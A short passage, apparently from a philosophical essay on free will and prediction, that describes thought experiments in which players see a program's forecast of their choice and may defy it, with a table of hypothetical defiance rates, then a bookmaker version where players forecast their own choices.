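| Shown 2 seconds before | defying it | close to 0% |
| Shown 2 seconds before | fulfilling it | close to 100% |
| Shown 0.1 seconds before | defying it | 55% |

Programmers could then redesign the program to allow for the player's reaction. If players can always defy a forecast shown two seconds ahead, no redesign will help as long as the program still predicts a definite act. If an improved program kept being right when players saw its forecasts, the theorem would still hold, but the argument about human learners would be wrong to assume that players are free to act against a forecast.

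In a second version, players would write down their own forecasts of what they would choose, and a bookmaker would pay them for doing the opposite. Half of the players would get a notebook, a record of their past choices and as much time as they liked. If people misjudge ordinary tasks, such as how long an essay will take, because of limited memory or neglected experience, this help should make those forecasts more accurate. It should not improve forecasts that players are paid to contradict.
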